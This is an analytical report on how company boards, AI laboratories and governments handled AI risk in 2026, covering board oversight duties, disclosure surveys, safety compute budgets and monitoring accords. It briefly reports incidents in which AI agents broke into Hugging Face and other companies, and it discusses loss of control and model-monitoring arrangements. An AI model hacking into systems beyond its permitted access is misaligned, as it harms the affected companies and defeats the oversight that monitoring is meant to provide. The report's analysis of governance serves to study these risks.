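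There was less progress on slowing down. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of his company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model handles text after the first stage of training. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 with Anthropic's chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and described the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so a company might stay under the limit while its finished model became much more capable.

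Nearly three months after the call, the two companies were still discussing how to measure a limit. That discussion is necessary because Altman's promise of progress "slower than it otherwise could be" is almost impossible to check from outside, since no one can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The rapid improvement that Kinniment and colleagues found in November does not show that the promise was empty, because developers had probably done much of the work on those models before September.

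In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlines principles for a federal law. He also welcomes a White House agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small beginning to his third step. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports many of these proposals but thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is still "woefully inadequate," and that the company is racing toward superintelligence to set a good example for its competitors.

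Even so, the companies did more after September 2026 than after the pause letter of 2023, when no pause followed and no outside team worked inside a laboratory. This may be because in 2026 the laboratories' own leaders proposed measures they were willing to accept, whereas the 2023 request to stop came from outsiders.

### Incidents at ordinary companies

Most executives do not run a laboratory, and the incidents at their own organizations are less dramatic. IBM commissioned a survey of 3,221 senior managers at organizations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Of those, 40 percent, or about a third of the whole sample,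 said their organization had changed its AI governance policy or framework in response.

IBM counted agent failures, exposed data, security breaches and bad decisions caused by AI errors as incidents, so the 80 percent figure could include anything from a serious breach to a faulty recommendation that somebody caught in time. The survey ran from September 14 to 24, starting two days after Amodei's essay appeared. Managers who had just read about rogue agents may have remembered more incidents or been quicker to call something an AI incident.

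The 40 percent figure can make the response to incidents look weaker than it was, because an organization may have fixed the software or retrained its staff without changing its policy, and some policies may already have been adequate. It can also overstate the response, since managers were describing their own organizations and changing a document is easy. In the filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, only about 1 percent of incidents led to a specific revision of the risk factors. Investors may not need to know about most incidents, but the gap between the two figures is a reason not to treat the survey as a measure of what organizations do.

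The respondents expected to need better controls soon. Three quarters thought AI agents would have some power to make decisions by 2027, but 37 percent said they had governance designed to grow with the number of agents. IBM sells AI technology and consulting, and a finding that large companies are unprepared for AI helps it sell both.

KPMG's US chief executive, Tim Walsh, said in November that his conversations with chief executives about AI now center on transforming the business and on cyber risk, while fears about the workforce have faded (Revell, 2026, *Boardroom AI talks turn from job cuts to cyber threats*). He cited Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. This is his impression of talks with clients, and KPMG hopes to earn a great deal from securing their computer systems. But it is consistent with KPMG's October poll, in which chief executives ranked cybersecurity first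 among the risks. In another survey, nearly half of corporate directors thought board members need cybersecurity expertise (Geller, 2026, *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness*).

If Walsh is right, new capabilities did renew leaders' attention, but to a different risk from the one that worried Amodei. He looked at agents that could hack and worried about losing control of them. A bank or a retailer that hears of the same ability worries that criminals will use it against the company, which already has a security chief, a budget and probably an insurance policy for such attacks. Most companies have no similar arrangements for loss of control. Walsh has also argued, as Lichtenberg reported, that AI safety is not another Y2K, the computer-date problem that companies rushed to fix before the year 2000. Executives could stop thinking about Y2K once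 the deadline had passed, whereas attackers will keep getting better models.

### Whether repeated incidents alarm people or bore them

Repeated incidents could also have the opposite effect, with people reacting less each time something similar happens. If four in five large organizations had an AI incident that reached their leaders in a single year, such incidents are already normal for many of them. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that people do not tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures."

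Research suggests that people's reaction to a near miss depends partly on how they describe it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin studied decisions about hurricanes and deepwater drilling. People who thought of an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Those who thought of it as a disaster that almost occurred were more willing to take precautions.

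The Hugging Face break-in harmed nobody, which an executive could take as proof that AI accidents are manageable. OpenAI and Amodei encouraged people to see it as a disaster that almost occurred by calling it a warning shot and describing what more capable agents might have done. This works less well each time. If agents break into ten more companies and nobody gets hurt, an executive may reasonably start to doubt anyone who keeps calling these incidents near-disasters.

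So far the public has shown little sign of getting used to news about AI risk or of growing more alarmed by it. Coxon's resignation post drew far more views than Leike's did in 2024, and Australia's government reacted strongly to the Medicare breach even though it learned of the breach after the Hugging Face attack. But the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do them more harm than good barely changed over the summer.

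A repeat of IBM's survey in 2027 would help, but its results would be hard to interpret. If the share of organizations that change their policy after an incident fell from 40 to 20 percent, leaders might have stopped caring, or they might have written good rules the first time that didn't need changing. Counting repeat incidents at the same organization would distinguish these explanations better than counting policy changes.

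## The view that rules and board duties hold attention in place

On the institutional view, company leaders will keep dealing with AI risk if a director or manager is formally responsible for it, even when nothing has frightened them lately.

American accounting law offers a precedent. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers of public companies to assess their financial controls every year. They still do this, though probably few of them think much about Enron now. Some surely treat the assessment as a routine task, so a duty of this kind is better at making companies spend time and complete paperwork than at keeping their leaders worried.

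### How a duty reaches the agenda

Boards usually assign responsibility in a committee charter, which sets out what a group of directors must oversee. Once AI is in the charter, the corporate secretary puts it on the committee's calendar, a manager has to prepare a report for the meeting, and someone takes minutes. As Ocasio's theory implies, this routine does more to keep the board's attention on AI than the directors' feelings about it.

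The charter also narrows what the committee looks for. If it mentions data privacy and suppliers, the manager will report on those, and loss of control will come up only if a director asks.

Boards that assign AI oversight to a committee mostly choose the audit committee, according to Niemann, who leads the audit committee forum at the accounting and consulting firm EY. The charters of other committees, such as those for technology or governance, more often include this duty and describe it more fully. Audit committees already oversee the accounts and, at 78 percent of the large companies EY studied, cybersecurity, so they could easily have little time left for AI.

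### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Delaware law gives directors a personal reason to keep AI on the agenda. Most large American companies are incorporated there, and since the *Caremark* decision of 1996 its courts have held that directors must make an effort to learn whether their company is obeying the law. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the payments. The judge approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, and he called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

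The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the test in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. The plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just carelessness.

Shareholders rarely got far with such claims until 2019, when the court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell's managers handled food safety, but no board committee was responsible for it and the managers did not have to tell the board about problems. Two years later a lower court allowed a similar claim over the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

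Shareholders who suspect a failure of oversight normally begin by demanding the board's minutes. If the minutes never mention the risk that later caused a disaster, a judge can infer that the directors never discussed it. Cautious lawyers therefore tell boards to discuss AI regularly and to record that they did. In Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap*, lawyers at Alston & Bird warn that most companies have embraced AI without the governance structures or knowledgeable directors needed to oversee it, and that the risk of litigation is growing. Law firms earn money from this advice, so they have a reason to keep giving it.

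But directors may need to pay very little attention to satisfy a court. In late 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had used its product to get into its customers' systems, including those of US government departments. Shareholders sued, alleging that the board's committees had not reported to the full board on cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022 because the board had at least given the subject to committees, and he did not think their poor reporting amounted to bad faith. By that reasoning, directors who add AI to a committee's charter but seldom discuss it might still avoid liability.

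Delaware's judges have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk, as opposed to letting the company break the law. The duty of oversight therefore gives a board good reason to watch a hiring tool that could violate discrimination law, but much less reason to watch for a competitor with better software. None of these cases concerned AI. How much the duty will make boards pay attention to AI risk depends largely on whether legislatures pass AI laws that a company could break.

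### Investors and insurers

Investors can vote against directors who neglect AI, but few have a fixed policy of doing so. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* reports results from two surveys by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. In 2024, 65 percent of US investors thought every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI, and 49 percent wanted the duty written into a committee charter or a similar document. In 2025, 67 percent judged AI issues case by case and 29 percent had no benchmark or voting policy for them, which leaves about 4 percent who might apply a set rule.

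Glass Lewis said in its 2025 guidelines that it might recommend votes against the responsible directors where poor oversight of AI had materially harmed shareholders. This policy punishes boards after something has gone wrong, so it does little to keep their attention on AI in a year when nothing does. The firm has also said that in 2027 it will stop basing its recommendations on a single house policy.

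Shareholders can put questions about AI to a vote, usually by proposing that the company publish a report. Glass Lewis counted nine proposals on companies' use of AI in the 2025 season, the same number as in 2024, while technology proposals as a whole fell from 36 to 29. The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) found that proposals on human capital, environmental and social matters fell by more than 30 percent the following year. If AI proposals fell with them, investors put less formal pressure on boards in the year when AI incidents were most in the news.

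A proposal can fail even when it is popular. Wenger writes that several AI proposals at Meta in 2025 won a lot of support from shareholders unaffiliated with the company, but that the vote totals hid this because Meta's dual-class shares give some holders extra votes.

Insurers may be harder to ignore because they can refuse to pay. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many cyber insurers refused to cover companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. This gave finance directors a reason to ask about login security before every renewal, even if they had never taken an interest in it.

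Some insurers have begun to limit their cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader AI exclusion that also applies to directors' and officers' liability policies. Such an exclusion would matter to directors personally, because Delaware generally does not let a company reimburse them for settling a suit brought on the company's behalf. In the Boeing case, the insurers paid. A director without that cover would have a strong incentive to read the AI report carefully. But exclusions can also simply leave a company uninsured, and an insurer that refuses to cover AI has no reason to inspect how its customer uses it.

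### How far boards have gone

Formal oversight of AI spread quickly among the largest American companies between 2024 and 2025. EY studies the 80 Fortune 100 companies that file both annual reports and proxy statements. In 2024, 16 percent of them cited AI as a risk their board oversees, and in 2025, counting filings through July, 48 percent did. The share that had made a committee responsible for AI rose from 11 to 40 percent. These increases amount to about 25 and 23 companies. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) reports that 21 percent of the sample named the audit committee.

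The timing supports the institutional view. Companies were adding AI to their boards' duties in the same months that governments, at the Paris summit and in Washington, were shifting their focus from safety to growth. However, companies were also adopting AI rapidly, so the subject was still getting plenty of attention. EY's figures also end in July 2025, so they don't cover how boards reacted to the events of 2026.

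Other counts are much lower.

| Source | Companies | What the company disclosed | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, in Niemann | 80 of the Fortune 100 | AI among the risks the board oversees | 48 |
| EY, in Niemann | 80 of the Fortune 100 | A committee responsible for AI | 40 |
| Glass Lewis, in Wenger | S&P 100 | Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 54 |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | Board oversight of AI | 22 |
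| ISS-Corporate | Russell 3000 | Board oversight of AI | 6 |

All of these figures are for 2025. The last two come from ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance*. ISS-Corporate sells governance data and advice to companies, and its sister business ISS is Glass Lewis's main competitor. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) cites a related ISS report, which found that only 245 of more than 3,000 companies, about 8 percent, had board oversight of AI. Most of the 245 were in information technology and other industries heavily exposed to digital technology or automation.

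Almost every company in the S&P 500 is also in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US companies. If ISS-Corporate counted those companies in both rows, only about 3 percent of the smaller firms disclosed any board oversight of AI. If it counted them only in the S&P 500 row, 6 percent of the smaller firms did, and about 260 companies did in total, close to the 245 in the other report. Either way, S&P 500 companies were at least three times as likely as smaller ones to disclose it.

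Several differences between large and small companies could explain this. Large companies use more AI, attract more lawsuits, hear more from investors and employ people whose job is to write proxy statements. The British reports showed the same pattern, with far fewer AI risk disclosures from the smaller companies on AIM. But disclosure understates what small boards do. The SEC requires companies to describe the board's role in overseeing risk, but they don't have to mention AI. A six-person board that discusses AI informally may pay it more attention than a bank's technology committee does, yet never mention it in a filing.

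Disclosures can also overstate boards' attention to risk, because most of these committees oversee AI's opportunities too. Wenger describes the 2025 proxy statements of three companies. Citigroup's technology committee reviews the bank's policies on generative AI and trends, including AI, that may affect its strategy. Meta assigned AI oversight to its privacy and product compliance committee but did not disclose which directors know the field or any continuing education for directors. Lockheed Martin, the defense contractor, kept the main responsibility with the full board and assigned parts of it to three committees, one of which reviews AI in classified programs.

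Lockheed received no shareholder proposals on AI, and Wenger suggests that its disclosure and talks with investors may have prevented them. Lockheed may also have received none because activists who worry about deepfakes and children's safety have more to ask of Meta than of a company that builds fighter jets.

A committee needs a standard to judge managers by, and many do not seem to have one. In Glass Lewis's sample, 45 percent of companies disclosed a policy on how they use AI, 28 percent disclosed both a policy and board oversight, and 29 percent disclosed neither. So about a quarter of the largest companies disclosed board oversight of AI but no policy on its use.

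### What directors say they lack

Companies also now claim more AI expertise on their boards. The share of EY's sample that mentioned AI when describing directors' qualifications rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 44 percent in 2025. Morrison splits the 2025 figure into 35 percent with at least one director who had AI expertise and 15 percent that were looking for it, with some companies in both groups. Niemann found that most of the companies that added AI to directors' biographies did so for people already on the board. These directors' experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Some had no doubt learned a good deal in a year, but part of the increase was a change in how companies described the same people.

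The Conference Board found disclosed AI expertise in only 2.7 percent of directors, compared with EY's figure of 35 percent of companies. The figures differ mostly because EY counted companies rather than directors. A large company's board typically has about 11 members, so 2.7 percent of directors would mean roughly three experts for every ten boards.

Many directors say their boards need more expertise. About 600 directors of US public companies answered PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026). Asked to pick up to three skills that their board needed to strengthen, 71 percent chose AI. Fifty-five percent wanted at least one colleague replaced, and of those, 39 percent gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21 percent in 2025.

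But boards mostly do not recruit for AI expertise. When judging a candidate, 81 percent of directors considered a fit with the board's culture very important, compared with 27 percent for specialized expertise in a field such as AI or cybersecurity. Of the directors who wanted a colleague replaced, only 36 percent said their board considered skill gaps in succession planning. Boards could reasonably avoid hiring specialists because the other directors may leave the whole subject to them, but boards with that concern would likely train everyone else. They are probably not doing so, since 71 percent of directors are asking for more skill.

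PwC, like EY, sells auditing and consulting services to the companies whose directors it surveys, and it benefits if they feel unprepared. The question's format also helped produce a high figure, because picking AI as one of three weaknesses has no consequences for a director. The figure does not measure how much time the board spends on AI.

Asked to choose up to three AI risks, 69 percent of the directors surveyed named cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, 44 percent named large investments without clear returns, and 35 percent named reliance on AI that weakens people's own judgment. If boards write these concerns into their charters, directors will have a formal duty to pay attention to security and wasted money, but loss of control over AI would still get attention only from directors who happened to care about it.

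### What happened with cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the best test of the institutional view, since boards started treating it as their responsibility about a decade before AI. In October 2011 the SEC's staff advised that existing rules could require companies to disclose cyber risks and incidents, although no rule mentioned them by name. In 2018 the commissioners issued their own guidance, which also covered the board's role in overseeing the risk. Rules adopted in 2023 require companies to report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe every year how they manage cyber risk and which committee oversees it. The SEC had also proposed requiring companies to identify directors with cybersecurity expertise, but dropped the idea.

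EY reports that cyber disclosures by large companies have increased steadily since it began tracking them in 2018, so much of the increase came before the binding rules. In 2019, 3 percent of its sample mentioned using simulations or similar exercises to prepare for an attack, and by 2025, 58 percent did. The share that said they followed an outside security framework rose from 4 to 73 percent. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) reproduces EY's finding that 96 percent had a board committee responsible for cybersecurity in 2025, more than twice the share that had one for AI.

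Executives have not lost interest either. Chief executives of large companies still ranked cybersecurity first among the risks in KPMG's October 2026 poll, 15 years after the SEC's original guidance. But hackers never stopped, and a series of serious breaches would have kept executives interested without any committees, as the renewal view predicts. Sarbanes-Oxley is better evidence for the effect of rules, because its yearly assessments continued through long periods without a fraud on Enron's scale.

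Cybersecurity also shows how a rule can keep companies mentioning a risk while making what they say less informative. Research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' cyber warnings became a weaker guide to later breaches after the 2011 guidance. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies are careless and have a 10 percent chance of a breach each year, while the other 80 have a 2 percent chance. If only the careless companies warn investors, a company that warns is five times as likely to have a breach as one that doesn't. Then the regulator hints that everyone should mention cyber risk, and all 100 companies do. The average chance of a breach among companies that warn is now 3.6 percent, and a warning no longer helps an investor distinguish the careless companies from the rest.

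The careful companies in this example did nothing wrong, and having to write about security may even have made their directors think harder about it. But the text no longer shows which companies are worried.

Requiring companies to disclose facts may work better than asking them to warn of risks. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. A mining company can copy a rival's warning about accidents, but it has to report its own injuries. No comparable rule makes companies report AI incidents to investors. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, and the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported to the authorities, not the public.

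The SEC seems unlikely to require AI disclosures soon. Its advisory committee recommended them in December 2025, but the agency's chair had already rejected the idea. He has also withdrawn several proposals made under his predecessor, including one that would have required brokers and advisers to remove conflicts of interest from the AI tools they use with investors.

### How firm the AI rules are

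For most companies, the strictest AI rules have not yet taken effect. The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, so it affects ordinary employers and banks. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A board that assigned AI to a committee because of the Act now has at least 16 more months before most of these duties apply. Whether such committees keep preparing in the meantime would be a good test of how well a formal duty holds attention when its deadline is postponed.

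According to Niemann, American state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 136 of them in 40 states, mainly about deepfakes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is broader. It requires large developers to publish information about their safety practices and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. The same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so companies cannot be sure how long these laws will stand.

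Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stronger proposals arrived in the following months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

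| Bill | Who would test models | Other main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

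None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Only one Republican backs any of them, and that bill is the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues welcome the bills but note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which they consider a very long wait at the current pace of progress. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the bills' chances there, but Trump could still veto them. All three bills are aimed at developers of frontier models, so they contain little for a retailer's board to put on its agenda.

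The government already has considerable informal control over those developers. In May 2026 several of them voluntarily agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before release, according to an EY briefing on the order that followed. Trump signed that order on June 2, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony over concerns about a similar policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but later that month the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October the administration had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models it covers.

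Legal scholars and commentators have criticized this way of governing. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, sees the action against Anthropic as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system.

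Discretion of this kind probably gets more attention from the head of a laboratory than a settled rule would, because a laboratory head cannot leave the compliance department to handle a threat that could come at any time. But it is a poor basis for lasting attention, because a president can drop such a policy as quickly as he adopted it. Trump dropped his predecessor's safety review and later revived a version of it.

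The White House accord of September 2026 includes a formal board duty that covers loss of control, which is rare. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. All of them report to an independent committee of the board, which must make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. The arrangement closely resembles how companies already audit their accounts.

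The accord is voluntary, but on December 3 the companies agreed with the administration's task force on deadlines for four of its central goals, including hiring external auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Nobody has announced a penalty for missing these dates. Some of the committees may also struggle to be independent. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors who displease him.

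The companies also have not fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting. The board committees are due by January 31, 2027. They could meet on schedule and hear from the auditors even if no one has agreed which dangers the auditors should look for.

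## Whether attention has become spending on safety

Spending is a stricter test of how seriously leaders take AI risk than adding AI to a board committee's charter, which costs almost nothing. Safety investment means the money, staff and computing power used to prevent harm from AI. Frontier developers spend on research and on monitoring their own models, other companies spend on controls over the AI they use, and governments and charities fund testing and research outside the industry. These groups do not keep shared accounts of this spending, and the most informative figures are for computing power at two laboratories.

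### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety spending in July 2023, about five weeks after the extinction statement. It set up the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI smarter than all humans combined, and admitted that it did not yet know how to steer such a system. It promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Compute means computing power, which in practice is time on specialized chips. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was its chief scientist at the time.

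Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that amount. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request more in between, but that its managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

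Most of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One source said instead that the trouble had begun at the start. All the sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute."

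The promise was also too vague to enforce. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or only 1 or 2 percent at first with most of the total in the fourth year. If it meant the last, the company could have given the team very little until the summer of 2026 and still claimed to be on schedule.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of the company's broader research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight others who had left, including Schulman.

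That summer, OpenAI told US senators that the 20 percent had always covered safety work across the whole company and that it was still keeping the commitment. That may be true, but OpenAI had announced the team and the compute together, and outsiders could not check a company-wide total without knowing what OpenAI counted as safety work. A general shortage of chips might also explain the refusals, though the main reason to reserve a share of compute for a team is to protect it from shortages.

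Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team's share of the company's compute would have shrunk quickly, because the promise was for 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year. If its compute grew at the same rate and the team received 20 percent of the 2023 amount every year, the team's share would have fallen to about 7 percent after one year, 2 percent after two, and less than 1 percent after three.

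### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much compute it uses for safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, and that AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent. The two categories may overlap, because AI agents can also do safety research. Anthropic expected these numbers to change if developers coordinated to slow down, and said it would let outside evaluators monitor them.

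One week is a short sample, and Anthropic decided for itself what counted as safety. Still, the figure is more useful than OpenAI's promise, because it describes compute Anthropic had already used over a stated period.

OpenAI's newest figure is much larger, but it applies only to the work being monitored. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company began running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by whatever it covers. If it covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it would raise the total by only about 2 percent. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

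The company also stopped reinforcement-learning training, in which a model improves by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Such delays may cost a company racing to release models more than the monitoring does, yet they would not appear in a safety budget. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, but less than a month later Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown.

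The main developers had already begun weakening their safety pledges before the break-in. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached agreed danger limits. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Anthropic still had the best overall grade, a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute wrote the 2023 pause letter and is hardly a neutral grader, but readers can check the changes in published pledges themselves.

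A pledge to pause is a promise of future safety spending, since the company would give up revenue and its competitive position. Developers withdrew part of that promise while still funding safety research. The research uses a small share of their compute, whereas they could lose customers if they paused and their rivals did not.

In October Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty sets no minimum for safety spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and thinks it plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company about to sell shares has a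 reason to reassure investors about costs, so its leaders may be willing to spend more on safety than the filing suggests.

### A bigger budget and a smaller share

The figures from Epoch AI allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on compute for safety. The company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

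The estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps up the third-quarter rate for a full year, and that half of the money goes to research and development in both years. It also assumes that compute costs the same for all kinds of work, and that the July week was typical of 2026. The 20 percent safety share for 2023 is taken from OpenAI's promise and is only an illustration. The estimate does not include salaries.

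| | 2023 | 2026, at the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| All compute spending | $433 million | $40 billion |
| Research and development (half) | $217 million | $20 billion |
| Safety's share of research and development | 20% (assumed) | 6% |
| Compute spending on safety | $43 million | $1.2 billion |
| Safety's share of all compute spending | 10% | 3% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's spending on safety compute grew about 28-fold while its total compute spending grew about 92-fold, so safety's share fell by more than two thirds.

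The growth in safety spending is much more certain than the fall in its share of research and development. Even if Anthropic had used all its compute for safety in 2023, the $433 million would be little more than a third of the 2026 estimate. But if safety's share was really 3 percent in 2023, that share has since doubled.

Roughly 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and roughly 1,100 in 2025, counting policy and other non-technical work. That is nearly a threefold increase in three years, while Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold every year. Companies don't hire in proportion to the chips they buy, so the ratio of safety staff to compute was bound to fall. Even so, each person working on safety now has far more AI development to keep up with.

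If safety researchers face a fixed list of questions, the amount spent on safety matters more than the share, because $1.2 billion will answer more of them than $43 million, whatever else the company buys. The share matters more if each more capable model brings new ways to fail, since safety work then has to keep pace with the rest of the research. The 2026 incidents favor the second view, because agents that could break into another company raised problems that the chatbots of 2023 did not.

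Economists have begun to model how much difference a larger share for safety would make. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) describes a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the danger at later stages. When the laboratory moves compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent in one version of the model and from 25 to 14 percent in another.

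Taking the compute from capability research instead would give safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but customers would wait longer for better AI. Gan therefore finds that taking it from customers sacrifices less when the finished technology would benefit them greatly. These results depend on an assumed rate at which safety research reduces danger. If the real rate is much lower, the same compute provides much less protection.

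### Public and charitable money

Governments alarmed about AI in 2023 also put money into safety. Britain committed £100 million (about $125 million) to the task force that became its AI Safety Institute. That was more than a quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute in a little over a day. The American institute started with less, receiving up to $10 million from Congress for 2024.

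The institutes can do more than their budgets suggest, because developers have voluntarily let them test models before release. But testing takes skilled staff, and the laboratories can pay those people far more than a government can.

Some of the pressure for a stronger American institute comes from the industry. In a June 2026 policy blueprint, a frontier developer called for strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It also proposed writing the main state AI laws into federal law and then barring states from passing their own. Under these proposals, the developer would get a single set of rules in return for closer inspection.

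Charities paid for most AI safety research before the laboratories began funding it, and they now give far more than in 2015, when the two best-known research groups each had about $1 million a year. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, offered about $40 million for technical research. That is much less than a laboratory spends on compute, but it pays for people outside the laboratories who can criticize them.

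### Controls at companies that use AI

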